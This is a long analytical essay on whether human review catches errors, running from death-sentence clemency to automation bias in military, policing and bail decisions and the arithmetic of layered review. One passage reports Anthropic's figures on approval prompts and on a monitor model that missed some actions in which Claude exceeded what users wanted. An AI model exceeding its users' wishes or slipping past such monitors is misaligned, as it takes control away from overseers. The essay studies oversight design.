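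### The Home Secretary's mercy

For most of the first half of the twentieth century in Britain, a judge had to pass a death sentence on any adult whom a jury convicted of murder. The sentence was the same for a poisoner and for someone who had killed a dying relative out of pity, and only the Home Secretary could later treat them differently.

Home Office officials examined every death sentence, whether or not the prisoner asked for mercy. They collected the judge's report, police and medical reports and any petitions, and wrote their advice. The Home Secretary then decided whether to recommend a reprieve to the monarch, and didn't have to give reasons. A reprieve usually meant life imprisonment, though in practice prisoners were released after some years.

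Courts in England and Wales sentenced about 1,200 people to death between 1900 and 1949, according to the 1953 report of the Royal Commission on Capital Punishment. The Home Secretary reprieved about 45 per cent of them, including roughly nine in ten of the women and four in ten of the men. The rate was higher for women partly because mothers who killed their newborn babies were guilty of murder until Parliament changed the law in 1922, and home secretaries almost always spared them. The high reprieve rate mainly shows that the mandatory death sentence covered too many people, and it is weak evidence of how often juries convicted the innocent.

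### Derek Bentley

On the night of 2 November 1952, police found Derek Bentley, aged 19, and Christopher Craig, aged 16, on the roof of a warehouse in Croydon. An officer caught Bentley. Craig kept firing a revolver and, some minutes later, killed a policeman, Sidney Miles. The prosecution argued that Bentley shared responsibility because he had joined a plan to use violence and had shouted "Let him have it, Chris". Both denied that Bentley had said this, and the words could also have meant that Craig should hand over the gun.

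The jury convicted both Craig and Bentley. Craig was too young to hang, so only Bentley received a death sentence. The jury recommended mercy for him, but according to Capital Punishment UK, an enthusiast's history site, the judge, Lord Goddard, did not make the same recommendation to the Home Office. The site also repeats a claim that Goddard never expected Bentley to hang. If the claim is true, Goddard was relying on the Home Office to spare Bentley, while the Home Office may have been relying on Goddard's advice.

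The Court of Criminal Appeal dismissed Bentley's appeal on 13 January 1953. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then let the sentence stand. Papers released decades later showed that he had rejected the advice of his senior civil servants (Kirby, in *Bentley granted limited pardon*). Members of Parliament tried to debate the case, but the Speaker did not allow it before the execution, so the minister would have to answer to Parliament only after the sentence had been carried out. Bentley was executed on 28 January, fifteen days after losing his appeal.

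Bentley's sister Iris campaigned for him for almost forty years. In 1992 the Home Secretary refused a posthumous free pardon because his review had not established Bentley's innocence, according to The Independent's *Law Report*. The High Court considered the refusal of a reprieve "clearly wrong" even by the standards of 1953 and asked the Home Secretary to reconsider. In 1993 the government granted a pardon that covered the sentence but not the conviction.

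The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a new body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then examined the trial itself. It found that Goddard had not properly explained the burden and standard of proof to the jury. The court had also not heard about Bentley's mental health, and new psychiatric evidence gave reason to see his statements to the police differently (CCRC's *Bentley, Derek*). The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in July 1998.

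In 1953 the civil servants rightly advised the minister to spare Bentley, but they were advising only on mercy. They could see that Bentley, a teenager, was already in police custody when the shot was fired, and that the person who fired it would not be executed. The appeal court was responsible for catching the fault in Goddard's directions to the jury, but failed to do so. If the civil servants' advice had bound the minister, Bentley would have lived, but he might have remained a convicted murderer, because people campaign less hard for a man who has left prison.

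### Compulsory appeal in the United States

In most US states with the death penalty, the state's highest court reviews each death sentence even if the prisoner doesn't ask. The judges look for legal errors in the trial record and don't normally hear witnesses or consider new evidence. Under the Georgia law that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1976, the state court must also consider whether prejudice influenced the sentence and whether it is out of proportion to the sentences in similar cases. Prisoners can bring further challenges in state and federal courts.

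These courts stop far more executions than governors do. Court decisions reversed 49.9 per cent of the death sentences in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty Census*, while 15.7 per cent ended in execution. According to an earlier count in Good Authority's *Most death penalty sentences are overturned. Here's why that matters*, courts had overturned 3,194 of the 8,466 death sentences passed from 1973 to 2013 by the end of 2013. They struck down the law behind the sentence in 523 cases, overturned the sentence but left the conviction in place in 1,781, and overturned the conviction in 890.

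Only about one death sentence in ten was therefore overturned because the conviction was, and even some of those prisoners were guilty but had had an unfair trial. The appeals corrected many legal errors, some of which, such as hiding evidence from the defence, make a wrong verdict more likely. But a prisoner whose trial followed the rules and still reached the wrong verdict may have no grounds for appeal.

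### Why the Supreme Court called clemency a "fail safe"

Leonel Herrera claimed to be such a prisoner. One night in September 1981, somebody shot two police officers on the same road in Texas. A jury convicted Herrera of one murder and he pleaded guilty to the other. The evidence was strong. A witness identified him, and so did one of the officers before he died. Herrera's Social Security card lay beside the other officer's car, and he was carrying a letter that implied he had killed that officer. Ten years after the conviction, Herrera produced sworn statements that his brother, who had died in 1984, was the killer. One came from the brother's son, who said he had seen the shootings when he was nine.

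Texas gave prisoners 30 days to ask for a new trial because of new evidence. Herrera was years too late, so he turned to the federal courts. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected his claim. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the role of federal courts is to make sure states don't imprison people in violation of the Constitution, not to correct a jury's mistakes of fact. He added that a new trial after ten years might be less reliable than the first, because witnesses forget and evidence decays. Herrera could still ask the governor for clemency, which Rehnquist called the "fail safe" of the justice system.

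To support this, Rehnquist cited the law professor Edwin Borchard, who in 1932 had collected 65 wrongful convictions. Clemency had remedied 47 of them. But Borchard could include only mistakes that someone had discovered, so his cases can't show how many innocent prisoners asked for clemency and were refused.

The Texas rules that Rehnquist described also made clemency a poor last resort. For a full pardon on grounds of innocence, the state's board required either a unanimous recommendation from the current trial officials or a court's findings, along with witness statements. The Supreme Court was therefore directing innocence claims to a board whose rules sent prisoners back to the people and courts that had already turned them down. The governor could still commute a sentence on other grounds.

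The justices assumed, without deciding, that a "truly persuasive" demonstration of innocence might make an execution unconstitutional. The statements Herrera offered fell far short of that, since most were second-hand and they contradicted one another. Texas executed him in May 1993. The court has never settled how it would rule on a strong claim of innocence.

### How often the fail safe works

Since 1976, American states and the federal government have executed 1,693 people. Over the same period, governors, boards and presidents granted clemency on humanitarian grounds to 369, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What to Know* page on clemency (September 2026). Only eight of them received full pardons. About three-quarters of the grants came from ten mass decisions, such as Governor George Ryan's commutation of 167 death sentences in Illinois in 2003 and President Joe Biden's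 commutation of 37 of the 40 federal death sentences in December 2024. Fewer than 100 prisoners received clemency through a decision about their own case. Texas has carried out 600 executions and granted humanitarian clemency three times.

The center, which is critical of how states use the death penalty, also classified the reasons for 82 individual grants of clemency between 1977 and 2023 (Death Penalty Information Center's *Why Executive Officials Grant Clemency*). Almost 40 per cent involved an excessive sentence or a prisoner no guiltier than others who got lighter sentences. About a third involved possible innocence, so governors and boards sometimes act on doubts that the courts have left unresolved. But that is about 27 people in 47 years. The center also inferred the reason whenever an official gave none.

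A recent commutation resembles the mercy that Bentley's advisers wanted. Alabama had sentenced Charles Burton to death for a 1991 robbery in which another man fired the fatal shot. The gunman ended up without a death sentence. In March 2026, two days before Burton's execution date, Governor Kay Ivey commuted his sentence, saying it would be unjust to execute him and not the gunman.

Elections seem to affect clemency decisions. From 1977 to 2021, 53.6 per cent of clemency grants came when the executive wasn't running for re-election, but the share was 84.6 per cent where the executive decided alone (Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty*). The second figure should be read with care because a governor in a final term is never running. Still, the gap suggests that a board can make granting clemency safer for a politician by taking part of the blame. It can make refusal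 easier in the same way. In seven states the governor can grant clemency only if a board or advisory group recommends it, so the governor and the board can each leave the other to explain an execution.

Marcellus Williams's case shows that several reviewers can all decline to stop an execution. Missouri sentenced him to death for a 1998 murder, and the conviction relied on two witnesses who stood to gain from testifying. The local prosecutor asked a court to set the conviction aside, and the victim's family preferred a life sentence. DNA on the knife wasn't his, but tests in 2024 linked it to people from the prosecutor's office who had handled the weapon, so it did not point to another killer. The governor, the state's supreme court and the US Supreme Court each declined to intervene, and Missouri executed Williams in September 2024.

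The courts have exonerated far more condemned prisoners than governors have pardoned. Since 1973, 203 people have left death row after exoneration, having spent an average of 13 years under a death sentence. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1 per cent of the people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004 were innocent, but only 1.6 per cent of those sentenced had been exonerated.

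Many of the other 25 were probably not executed. Lawyers and courts examine death-row cases intensely, but much of that attention disappears once a sentence is reduced to life imprisonment, and the chance of exoneration then falls by almost 90 per cent. So if juries wrongly convicted any of the 37 prisoners whom Biden spared, those men are safe from execution but have probably lost most of their chance of exoneration.

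## Do human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors, and they do much better when they can check the system's output against something else. In one experiment, army cadets who could compare an aircraft with a guide rejected more than 90% of the wrong advice. In another, people who had to rely on memory usually gave up their own answer when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. It is harder to tell how well reviewers do at work, because organisations usually publish how often reviewers agree with a system rather than how many of its errors they catch.

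### What an agreement rate can't tell you

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. She stops 30 wrong recommendations and lets 70 through, and she also stops 45 of the 900 right ones. She agrees with the system 92.5 per cent of the time.

An agreement rate of 92.5 per cent doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is rubber-stamping. She would have the same rate whether she rejected 75 files at random and caught only seven or eight errors, or rejected 75 recommendations that were all wrong. The rate does limit the share of errors she can have caught. If a reviewer rejects a share r of all recommendations, and a share e of all recommendations are wrong, she can't have caught more than r/e of the errors, which here is 75 per cent. Finding out how many she did catch requires knowing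 which recommendations were wrong.

Her review leaves 115 mistakes (70 wrongful approvals and 45 wrongful refusals), compared with 100 for the machine alone. If H is the harm from a wrong act and B the benefit of a right one, as before, she avoids a harm of 30H and forgoes a benefit of 45B, so her review is still worthwhile if H is more than 1.5 times B. But it raises the share of right acts among those approved from 90 per cent to about 92.4, which is still below the 95 per cent threshold in the earlier example of a strike.

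If the machine improves until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong and she keeps the same habits, she stops 3 wrong acts and about 50 right ones. Her review then does more good than harm only if H is more than 16.5 times B. A reviewer who was useful can therefore become harmful as the machine improves, unless she also becomes more selective about what she stops.

### Less time for each case

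A reviewer with more files to check will let more errors through, even if the AI system is as accurate as before. In an eight-hour day, she can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 files, 72 seconds on each of 400, or 20 seconds on each of 1,440. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, an AI targeting system. Suppose a tenth of the files are wrong. If she has 40 files and catches 30 per cent of the errors, she misses about 3 a day. If she has 400 files and catches only 10 per cent, she misses 36.

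Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on human review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. If the load (V × L) grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps it within their time for only 2.6 more years, so Naito prefers to slow the load's growth. He describes the limit as an untested hypothesis and has in mind places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A military headquarters has more control over its load because it can choose how many proposals its software sends for review.

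Some evidence suggests that hurried reviewers become lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Reviewers may also use their limited time badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the kinds of answer the AI was likely to get wrong, or focused on borderline grades, and felt better about the work. These were design workshops and didn't establish which approach catches the most errors.

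### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its opinions were random.

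In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when a robot disagreed with them. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they did so 67.3 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory. Online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants changed their decisions on whether to fire about as often as they changed their answers.

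It is reasonable to change your mind if you think your adviser knows better. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and in both experiments the people who deferred to it had been less sure of their first answer. Their mistake was to trust the robot without evidence that it was good at the task, which they couldn't get because nobody told them after a round who had been right. An officer who approves strikes can also go weeks without learning whether a decision was right. But the participants weren't soldiers, and the researchers designed the task to create uncertainty, not to resemble real targeting.

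An earlier and larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), found people less easily swayed. It tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it.

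Changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right, though, and many participants were close to guessing. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected by chance, so it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, when participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wings and tails, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for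 the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

This is the most encouraging result for military reviewers, and training may explain it. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but accept that they can't prove the training made the difference.

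Both groups also reportedly rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would be a serious drawback. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI adviser appeared in about four rounds out of nine, so the whole group had about 520 easier rounds with an AI adviser. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

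People's reassuring accounts of how they treat AI advice are weak evidence, because people can only report an influence they have noticed. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military ethics, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But in the drone experiments, which measured what people did, the robot changed most participants' minds.

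### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misclassified. It had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews had little time to check what the screen showed and little other information to check it against. American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, and the other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles.

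The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a battery under heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to deliberate, but it was poorly suited to a war in which most of the objects in the sky were friendly aircraft. A battery could also be largely isolated, with a weak link to its battalion and no shared picture from other radars, so a crew that doubted the label on the screen had few ways to check it.

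After the shootdowns, the head of the army's air defence branch asked its research laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* quotes his worries about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to SpaceNews, an official review found that the equipment meant to identify coalition aircraft as friendly "performed very poorly".

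The second shootdown also shows how a human step can fail to work as a check. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the crew had been holding its launchers back after the first accident. An officer then ordered the crew to make them ready in case they had to fire. He thought he was preparing for a decision, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired without a further order.

A rule that gives a crew more control over a system doesn't ensure that the crew can supervise it well. The official review recommended "more operator involvement and control", which would need new software, displays and training. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

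### VioGén and RisCanvi

Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer enters information about the case, and the program assigns the woman one of several risk levels. Her protection depends on the level, ranging from occasional police checks at the lowest levels to measures such as an alarm button at the highest. An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it.

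Almost every account of VioGén repeats that officers keep the program's score about 95 per cent of the time, a figure that AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces to a 2014 study. The figure doesn't show whether officers think hard about the scores, because careful officers would also keep about 95 per cent of them if 95 per cent were right. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, nevertheless infers from it that the algorithm is really making the decision.

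The ceiling described earlier, on how many errors officers could have caught, is more informative. According to official figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), about 14 per cent of the women whom the program scored as low risk reported further harm, or 140 in every 1,000. If officers raised 5 per cent of these scores, or 50 in every 1,000, they would miss at least 90 of the 140 women. Harm after a low score doesn't always mean the score was wrong, because low risk is not zero risk. Still, officers who changed so few scores can't have been finding most of the women in danger.

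The article also reports a *New York Times* finding that in 98 killings reviewed by judges, VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Judging the program by this figure requires knowing how many women get such scores. If 80 per cent of all women did, those with low scores would have been killed at about a third of the rate of the others, and the score would have been useful even though more than half of the victims had low scores. Women with high scores also get more protection, which should prevent some killings and make the program look less accurate than it is. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that the published research on VioGén is fairly positive, but critics object that the evaluations were done by people who work on the tool.

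Catalonia's prisons use a similar program, RisCanvi, to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its ratings inform decisions about leave and parole, and staff can change them. The Spanish press reported in 2021 that they did so in only about 3 per cent of cases. Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues later ran an experiment in which people predicted whether released prisoners would be back in prison within two years. Participants tended to predict more accurately with the help of a version of the tool. So when staff in Catalonia leave a rating unchanged, they may sometimes be sensibly deferring to a tool that predicts better than they do.

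### A trial with real defendants

To see how much a machine influences a reviewer, one needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues investigated this in a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. This score uses a defendant's age and criminal record to predict whether he will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. The judge received the score and its recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without them in odd-numbered cases.

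The first full analysis, published in 2023, covered 1,891 cases. Giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the bail decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. If the judge had copied the recommendations, his decisions would have differed between cases with and without the score, unless his own judgement already matched it. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

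Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues later compared decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The score didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following it automatically would have made the decisions worse, so the judge's review was worth having in this court. A language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse. The trial covered a simple points system in one county, and judges may respond differently to fluent written advice.

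### Approval prompts in AI agents

Programmers now review the actions of AI many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these requests, and it worries that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether this happens, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If fewer than 7 per cent are harmful, users could approve 93 per cent of requests whether they catch every harmful action or none.

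Users can also turn off an agent's requests for approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In effect, they had moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). This can be a good use of attention when mistakes are easy to reverse, but it is a poor one when the agent could delete the only copy of a database while the user is away.

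Anthropic's alternative to human review is a second AI model that checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. In the company's own test, this model missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Comparing it with human reviewers would require showing users the same 52 actions, mixed in with a normal day's requests.

### When the human makes it worse

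In July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to interpret these data. Under stress, they misread them and reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output, and write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian. This slightly overstates the system's role, because it supplied the data and left the identification to the crew.

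*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, covers many more cases. It examines bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent did better. These results are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge outperformed the score, because judges and algorithms both vary. A court should therefore find out which judges' overrides help before it encourages all of them to override more or less often.

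An article from Modern War Institute argues generally against overrides in combat. Soldiers who know that a white van is a threat judge each one they see by how it moves and how close it is to known dangers. The article argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, programmers can build them into a model, and that if a situation is too unusual for the model, a frightened soldier may do no better. This argument is persuasive when the soldier and the model have the same information, but it fails when the soldier knows something the model doesn't, such as a radio report that a family is fleeing in a white van.

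### What helps a reviewer pay attention

Designers often have the system explain its recommendations to help reviewers, but the results have been poor. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which people accepted wrong recommendations and explanations did not reliably correct this. In an experiment published in 2021 by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The explanation comes from the same system as the error, so a system that has mistaken a school for a barracks can cite features of a barracks that it has wrongly detected.

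Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make people think before relying on an AI's suggestions in a task about planning healthy meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked or after a wait. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that helped most. But in Holbrook's drone experiments, everyone gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still abandoned that answer when the robot disagreed. Recording the first answer at least lets a supervisor see how often a reviewer changes her mind, and in which direction.

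The cadets in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of images shown for 0.65 seconds each. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results. It also suggests spending money on a separate source of evidence before a better screen. For a strike, that source could be recent imagery that the targeting software hasn't processed.

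Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people did a visual search task that resembled checking luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a similar pattern with automation, where people make more errors from over-relying on a machine when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

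Airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the real bags. An organisation that reviews AI decisions could do the same with known errors. This keeps reviewers expecting mistakes and measures the share they catch, which can't be learned from how often they agree with the AI. If a reviewer rejects 30 of 100 planted errors, she probably catches between 21 and 39 per cent of errors of that kind. The method tests only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. An army using it would also have to be certain that a planted error, if approved, could never lead to a real strike.

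The simplest remedy is to limit the caseload. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each file can review 48 in eight hours, and the rest have to wait. If proposals take effect unless a reviewer vetoes them, the waiting ones would go ahead unread, so the limit has to apply to the number of proposals the system may make.

Some organisations would instead send reviewers only the cases in which the system seems unsure. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that the share of cases sent can depend heavily on how the system is set up. She had eight set-ups of the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. All eight were 68 to 70 per cent accurate, but the same rule for flagging doubtful answers sent 0.9 per cent of them to a reviewer under one set-up and 41.0 per cent under another. Part of that gap came from the way she extracted the confidence scores, which were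 not true probabilities of being right. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label, so a reviewer who received only disputed answers would not have seen any of these.

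## How are layers of review designed, and do more layers help?

Another reviewer helps most when she can catch errors that her colleagues miss. She helps much less if everyone reads the same file or trusts someone else to have read it. Even a fully independent reviewer whose approval is required will refuse some proposals that should go ahead. In the worked example below, two reviewers do much better than one, three do a little better than two, and a fourth makes the result slightly worse.

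### Choices in building a chain of review

The designer of a layered review must decide which decisions to delegate, what sends a case to a higher level, whether reviewers see each other's views, and what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. Many proposals for human oversight leave these questions open. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that the literature often invokes human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

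The defence of American bases against drones shows how delegation can go wrong. Guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets the heads of the military services decide which sites qualify for protection and delegate that power to their service chiefs (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). Commanders on the ground have discretion to act against the drones, according to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. An earlier delegation had made the services responsible for keeping the list of protected sites, but the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the services still kept separate lists that disagreed. A commander whose base appeared on only one list had reason to doubt what he was allowed to do.

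A new layer also catches only the errors that its reviewer is equipped to detect. In February 2026, border officers near El Paso fired a borrowed military laser at what they took to be drug cartels' drones and hit metallic party balloons, according to an opinion column, The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Hegseth had approved the loan of the laser, but nobody coordinated its use with the aviation regulator, which then temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport. Coordination could have kept aircraft out of danger, but the officers might still not have learned that their targets were balloons.

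A case can move up the chain because the expected harm is large, the target belongs to a reserved class such as hospitals, two reviewers disagree, or time has run out. Each trigger misses some problems. A casualty estimate doesn't help if the staff have misidentified the building, and reviewers won't disagree over a mistake they all make. A trigger is weakest when the person proposing the act controls it, since a planner can avoid senior review by lowering his casualty estimate below the cut-off.

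Letting reviewers see each other's views saves work, and a reviewer who reads her colleague's reasoning may find flaws in it. She may also defer to him, especially if he outranks her. To limit this kind of deference, the most junior member of an American court-martial voted first under the old Articles of War, and members now vote by secret written ballot. A simple compromise is to have each reviewer record an answer before seeing anyone else's, then let them debate their answers.

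When a reviewer doesn't reply, the case can pass to someone else instead of being confirmed or vetoed by default. This keeps a person in charge of the decision, but that person may know less about the case than the first reviewer.

### Both must approve, or either may

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. Using economic projects as examples, they compared two extreme structures, a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve it alone.

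Let f be the probability that a reviewer approves a given kind of proposal, and suppose that two equally good reviewers judge independently. If both must approve, the proposal passes with probability f × f, or f². If either may approve, it fails only when both refuse, which has probability (1 − f)². It therefore passes with probability

1 − (1 − f)² = 2f − f²

Unless f is 0 or 1, f² is smaller than f and 2f − f² is larger, for good and bad proposals alike. Requiring both approvals therefore reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful refusals, while requiring only one does the opposite.

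Suppose each reviewer approves 30 per cent of wrong proposals and refuses 5 per cent of right ones. The last column of the table applies these rates to 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong. It assumes, as before, that a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a right one is good (H = 19B). Refusing all 100 would score zero, and approving all 100 would score −100B.

| Who must approve | Wrong proposals approved | Right proposals refused | Net value |
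| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 28.5B |
| Both of two | 9% | 9.75% | 64.1B |
| All of three | 2.7% | 14.3% | 72.0B |
| All of four | 0.8% | 18.5% | 71.8B |
| Either of two | 51% | 0.25% | −7.1B |
| Any two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% | 48.3B |

A second reviewer is well worth adding here, but a fourth is not, because the first three have already stopped nearly all the wrong proposals and most of those the fourth refuses are right. These figures exclude salaries and delay, which would weaken the case for the third reviewer too.

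The best number of reviewers also depends on how often the software is wrong. If only one proposal in a hundred were wrong, adding a second reviewer who also had to agree would be worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong strike (H) were more than about 22 times the benefit of a right one (B). At H = 19B, one reviewer would therefore be better than two.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought that the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. That may be right for investment, where a second bank can fund a good idea that the first one rejected. A polyarchy would be dangerous for air strikes, because a planner whose proposal was refused could keep looking for a commander who would approve it. In the example above, this would turn a useful review into one that does net harm.

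A committee can require any number of votes, from one to all of them. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, work out the best committee size and level of consensus, given the cost of each evaluation. Requiring two votes out of three gives fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer does, as the last row of the table shows. The results are the same if two reviewers read every file and a third reads only the files on which they disagree, about 13 in 100.

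Under the Moore–Shannon theorem, unreliable parts can in principle make a perfectly reliable system. Sah (1991) points out that this requires an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

The formulas hold only if every reviewer answers. Suppose the second of two reviewers is overloaded and answers only 60 per cent of proposals in time. If her silence counts as approval, 17.4 per cent of wrong proposals get through, almost twice as many as when she always answers. If it counts as refusal, only 5.4 per cent get through, but 46 per cent of right proposals are refused.

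### When the second reviewer follows the first

The 9 per cent figure also depends on the two reviewers judging independently. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's answer 80 per cent of the time and judges for herself in the other 20 per cent. The first reviewer passes 30 per cent of the wrong proposals. The second then passes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86 per cent, of those. Together they miss 25.8 per cent of the wrong proposals, only slightly fewer than the 30 per cent the first reviewer would miss alone.

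Copying also reduces the second reviewer's wrongful refusals, so she isn't doing harm. The danger is that people above her believe the 9 per cent figure and rely on it, perhaps by sending more proposals or skipping a check of their own.

Reviewers may also relax because they know someone else is checking. If each then misses half of the wrong proposals, two independent reviewers together miss 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). If each misses more than about 55 per cent, the pair does worse than one careful person working alone. Reviewers can also relax and copy at the same time. If each misses half when judging alone, but the second copies the first 80 per cent of the time, together they miss 45 per cent.

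Reviewers who read the same file can miss the same errors, even if none of them copies another or relaxes because others are checking too. Suppose that 20 per cent of wrong proposals contain a mistake that the file doesn't show, such as an old map that labels a school as a barracks. A reviewer who misses an eighth of the visible errors then misses 30 per cent of wrong proposals overall. A second reviewer of the same file reduces that to about 21 per cent, but adding more reviewers can't bring it below 20. The many readers of the Houston court-martial transcripts faced the same limit.

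All these cases fit one formula. If each reviewer misses a share m of wrong proposals, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If m is 0.3, this gives 9 per cent when r is 0 and 30 per cent when r is 1. The reviewer who copies 80 per cent of the time has an r of 0.8. To know how much its second layer helps, an organisation needs to measure r as well as each reviewer's own error rate.

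### Sagan on redundancy

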